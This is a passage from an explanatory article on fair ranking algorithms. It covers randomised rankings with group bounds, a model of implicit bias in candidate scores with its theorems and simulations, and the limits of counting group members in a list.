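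This lottery doesn't solve the problem of near-equal candidates either. If the score order already meets the bounds, the constraints don't move anyone down, so the lottery returns the score order every time.

The 2023 method of Gorantla and colleagues handles near-equal candidates by letting the designer set a minimum probability for each person to appear in each block of places, such as a page of results. One natural choice is the probability that the person belongs there, given the uncertainty in the scores. Two people with almost the same score then have almost the same minimum probability of appearing on the first page.

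1. Linear programming finds the probability of each person taking each place that gives the highest expected utility, subject to the individual minimums and the average group counts.
2. The method adds up each person's probabilities within each block.
3. It splits these totals into a set of whole assignments of people to blocks, each of which meets the group limits.
4. It draws one assignment at random and sorts the people in each block by score.

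In the tests, a competing lottery that met the group limits only on average sometimes broke them in a single list. Assigning individuals to blocks first prevents this. Whole assignments to blocks that respect the group limits always exist, but complete rankings that respect them may not. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives recruitment as an example where every list may need to be fair.

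Under logarithmic weights, the expected utility is at least 81% of the best possible under the same rules when blocks have two places, 71% when they have three and 64% when they have four. This lower bound is the average weight in the first block divided by the weight of first place, and it falls to 45% for a page of ten. Actual losses were much smaller. The method lost at most 6% of utility compared with the alternatives, with blocks of eight to 20 places.

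As with other limits on blocks, the lists stay close to prefix bounds only if the blocks are short.

### If the scores are right, and if they are biased

A lottery changes who is ranked lower because of the bounds, but an employer may object to having bounds at all. If the scores correctly predict how well people would do the job, B4's expected performance is ten points below A7's, and no reordering can improve on the score order. In that case, bounds that change the order reward group membership over merit.

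That objection depends on the scores measuring merit. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) criticises fair-ranking methods for a "tenuous assumption of relevance as worthiness". It argues that a relevance score should be credible, consistent, stable, comparable between items and available for all of them. In tests on three datasets, scores based on users' clicks did not always meet these conditions.

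*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) shows that bounds can increase the true utility of a ranking when the scores are biased. In the paper's model, each candidate has a true utility w, but the employer sees only an observed utility. This equals w for members of group A and βw for members of group B, where β is between 0 and 1. If a candidate belongs to several disadvantaged groups, the observed utility is w multiplied by each group's factor.

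Suppose β is 0.8 in the running example. The true scores of B1 to B4 are then about 106, 88, 69 and 63 instead of 85, 70, 55 and 50. The ten best candidates are A1 to A6 and B1 to B4, the same ten people as on the repaired list. The only mistake left is that B1 is ranked third instead of first.

| | Score order | Repaired list | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| True DCG if the scores are correct | 377.0 | 373.1 | 377.0 |
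| True DCG if β is 0.8 | 396.0 | 398.5 | 402.3 |

With this much bias, the bounds recover 40% of the lost utility, a gain of 2.5. Without bias, they reduce utility by 3.9. An employer who cares only about utility and thinks these are the only two possibilities should use the bounds only if the probability of bias is above about 60%.

The benefit can be larger when there are more candidates. Suppose A and B have 500 candidates each, with true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer selects 100 people without regard to their order. If β is 0.8, nobody in B appears to have a utility above 0.8, but about 100 members of A do. An employer who selects by score therefore takes almost everyone from A, and the average true utility of those selected is about 0.90. If half of the places must go to B, the employer selects the best 50 from each group, and the average rises to about 0.95,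 which is almost the highest possible.

Celis and colleagues prove a general version for rankings. The employer ranks by the biased scores, except that B's share of every prefix must be at least its share of the pool. As the list grows, the expected true utility approaches that of the best possible ranking. With logarithmic weights, the proportional shortfall shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√n. The employer does not need to know β, which is hard to measure.

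The theorem assumes that the two groups don't overlap, that their true utilities come from the same uniform distribution, and that β is the same for everyone in B. The place weights must fall gradually, and the list must be no longer than the smaller group. The running example fails the last condition because it has ten places and only eight members of B. The proof doesn't specify the constant in the shortfall, so it doesn't show how well the bounds work on a short list.

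A separate theorem holds without any assumption about the distribution. For any set of true utilities and any value of β, some table of minimums recovers the best ranking. Each minimum in that table equals the number of members of a group in a given prefix of the true ranking. But an employer who knew those numbers would already know a lot about the true ranking.

The assumption that both groups have the same distribution of true utility matters most, because the two sides usually disagree about it. If it holds and the scores are unbiased, the score order is already close to proportional, and the bounds displace few people. If group B's true utility is lower, the bounds displace more people whose true utility is higher. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether they are biased or reflect a real difference, since either can produce the same list.

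Celis and colleagues simulated shortlists of 100 from 1,000 candidates, using the distribution of men's and women's scores in the IIT exam. They treated the scores as true utilities and multiplied the women's by a half or a quarter to imitate a biased interviewer. Requiring a minimum share of women, up to their share of the pool, increased the shortlist's true utility. When no bias was added, the minimums hardly reduced true utility unless they were very high. The simulation tests how well the minimums work if bias takes this form, but not whether real interviewers are biased in this way.

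In another simulation, they assumed that the exam understated women's ability, and rescaled women's scores so that both genders had the same average. They then filled 10,000 university places. Minimum shares for women between 11% and 19.4% raised the average true utility of those admitted, and 15% raised it most. Women were 25% of the candidates, so full proportional representation would have lowered the average. The target that best corrects a bias can therefore differ from a group's share of the candidates. Here it was lower because women's scores varied less than men's, so fewer women were among the very highest scorers even after the correction.

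If an interviewer deliberately gives members of B scores close to zero, no reasonable rescaling of the scores will fix the result, but a lower bound will still give B its required number of places. The bound doesn't stop the interviewer from distorting the order within B.

### What counting members misses

Prefix bounds apply to the number of group members in a ranking but not to how those members are portrayed. Gorantla and colleagues (2020) distinguish the sufficient presence of groups from proper representation, which means avoiding portrayals that harm them. An image search for "doctor" could show women in half of the top ten results and pass at every prefix, even if most of those women were shown assisting a man.

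Counting also treats members of a group as interchangeable. In the university admissions example of Zehlike and colleagues, balancing the four interview places by gender still leaves out both Black applicants, who make up a quarter of the pool. A separate minimum for Black applicants would reveal the problem. The 2023 lottery can also handle nested groups, such as Black women within the group of all women.

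Members of the same group can also differ in non-demographic ways, such as how long they have used a platform. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) points out that platforms often know more about long-time users. Newcomers may therefore get less reliable scores than established members of their group, and a ranking can meet the group's minimum with established members alone.

Patro and colleagues also warn that fair-ranking rules can encourage sellers to list near-copies of the same item. Under a prefix bound, one seller's copies could fill most of the places meant for a whole group.

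A place on a list helps a candidate only if readers act on it. Suppose group B holds four of ten places, but an employer is half as likely to contact a member of B as a member of A. If position has no effect, B gets 25% of the contacts instead of 40%. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that a biased manager can refuse to hire anyone from a group, whatever the ranking.

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) tested whether fair rankings increase the selection of under-represented candidates, using a large simulated hiring study with data from TaskRabbit, a site for freelance work. They generally did, but the effect depended heavily on the type of job and on the candidates' profiles. The result supports using such rankings, but the same bounds may not help equally for every vacancy.

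It also matters when a group gets its places. Patro and colleagues note that candidates need attention before a vacancy is filled, and that early clicks or sales can raise an item's estimated relevance and therefore its later rankings. Two lists can meet the same bounds even if one gives a group its places only after the best opportunities have gone.

Data on what happens after the ranking are often missing. In their audit of the job portal Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers could see which candidates the recruiters contacted, but the company doesn't know whether employers hired those candidates.
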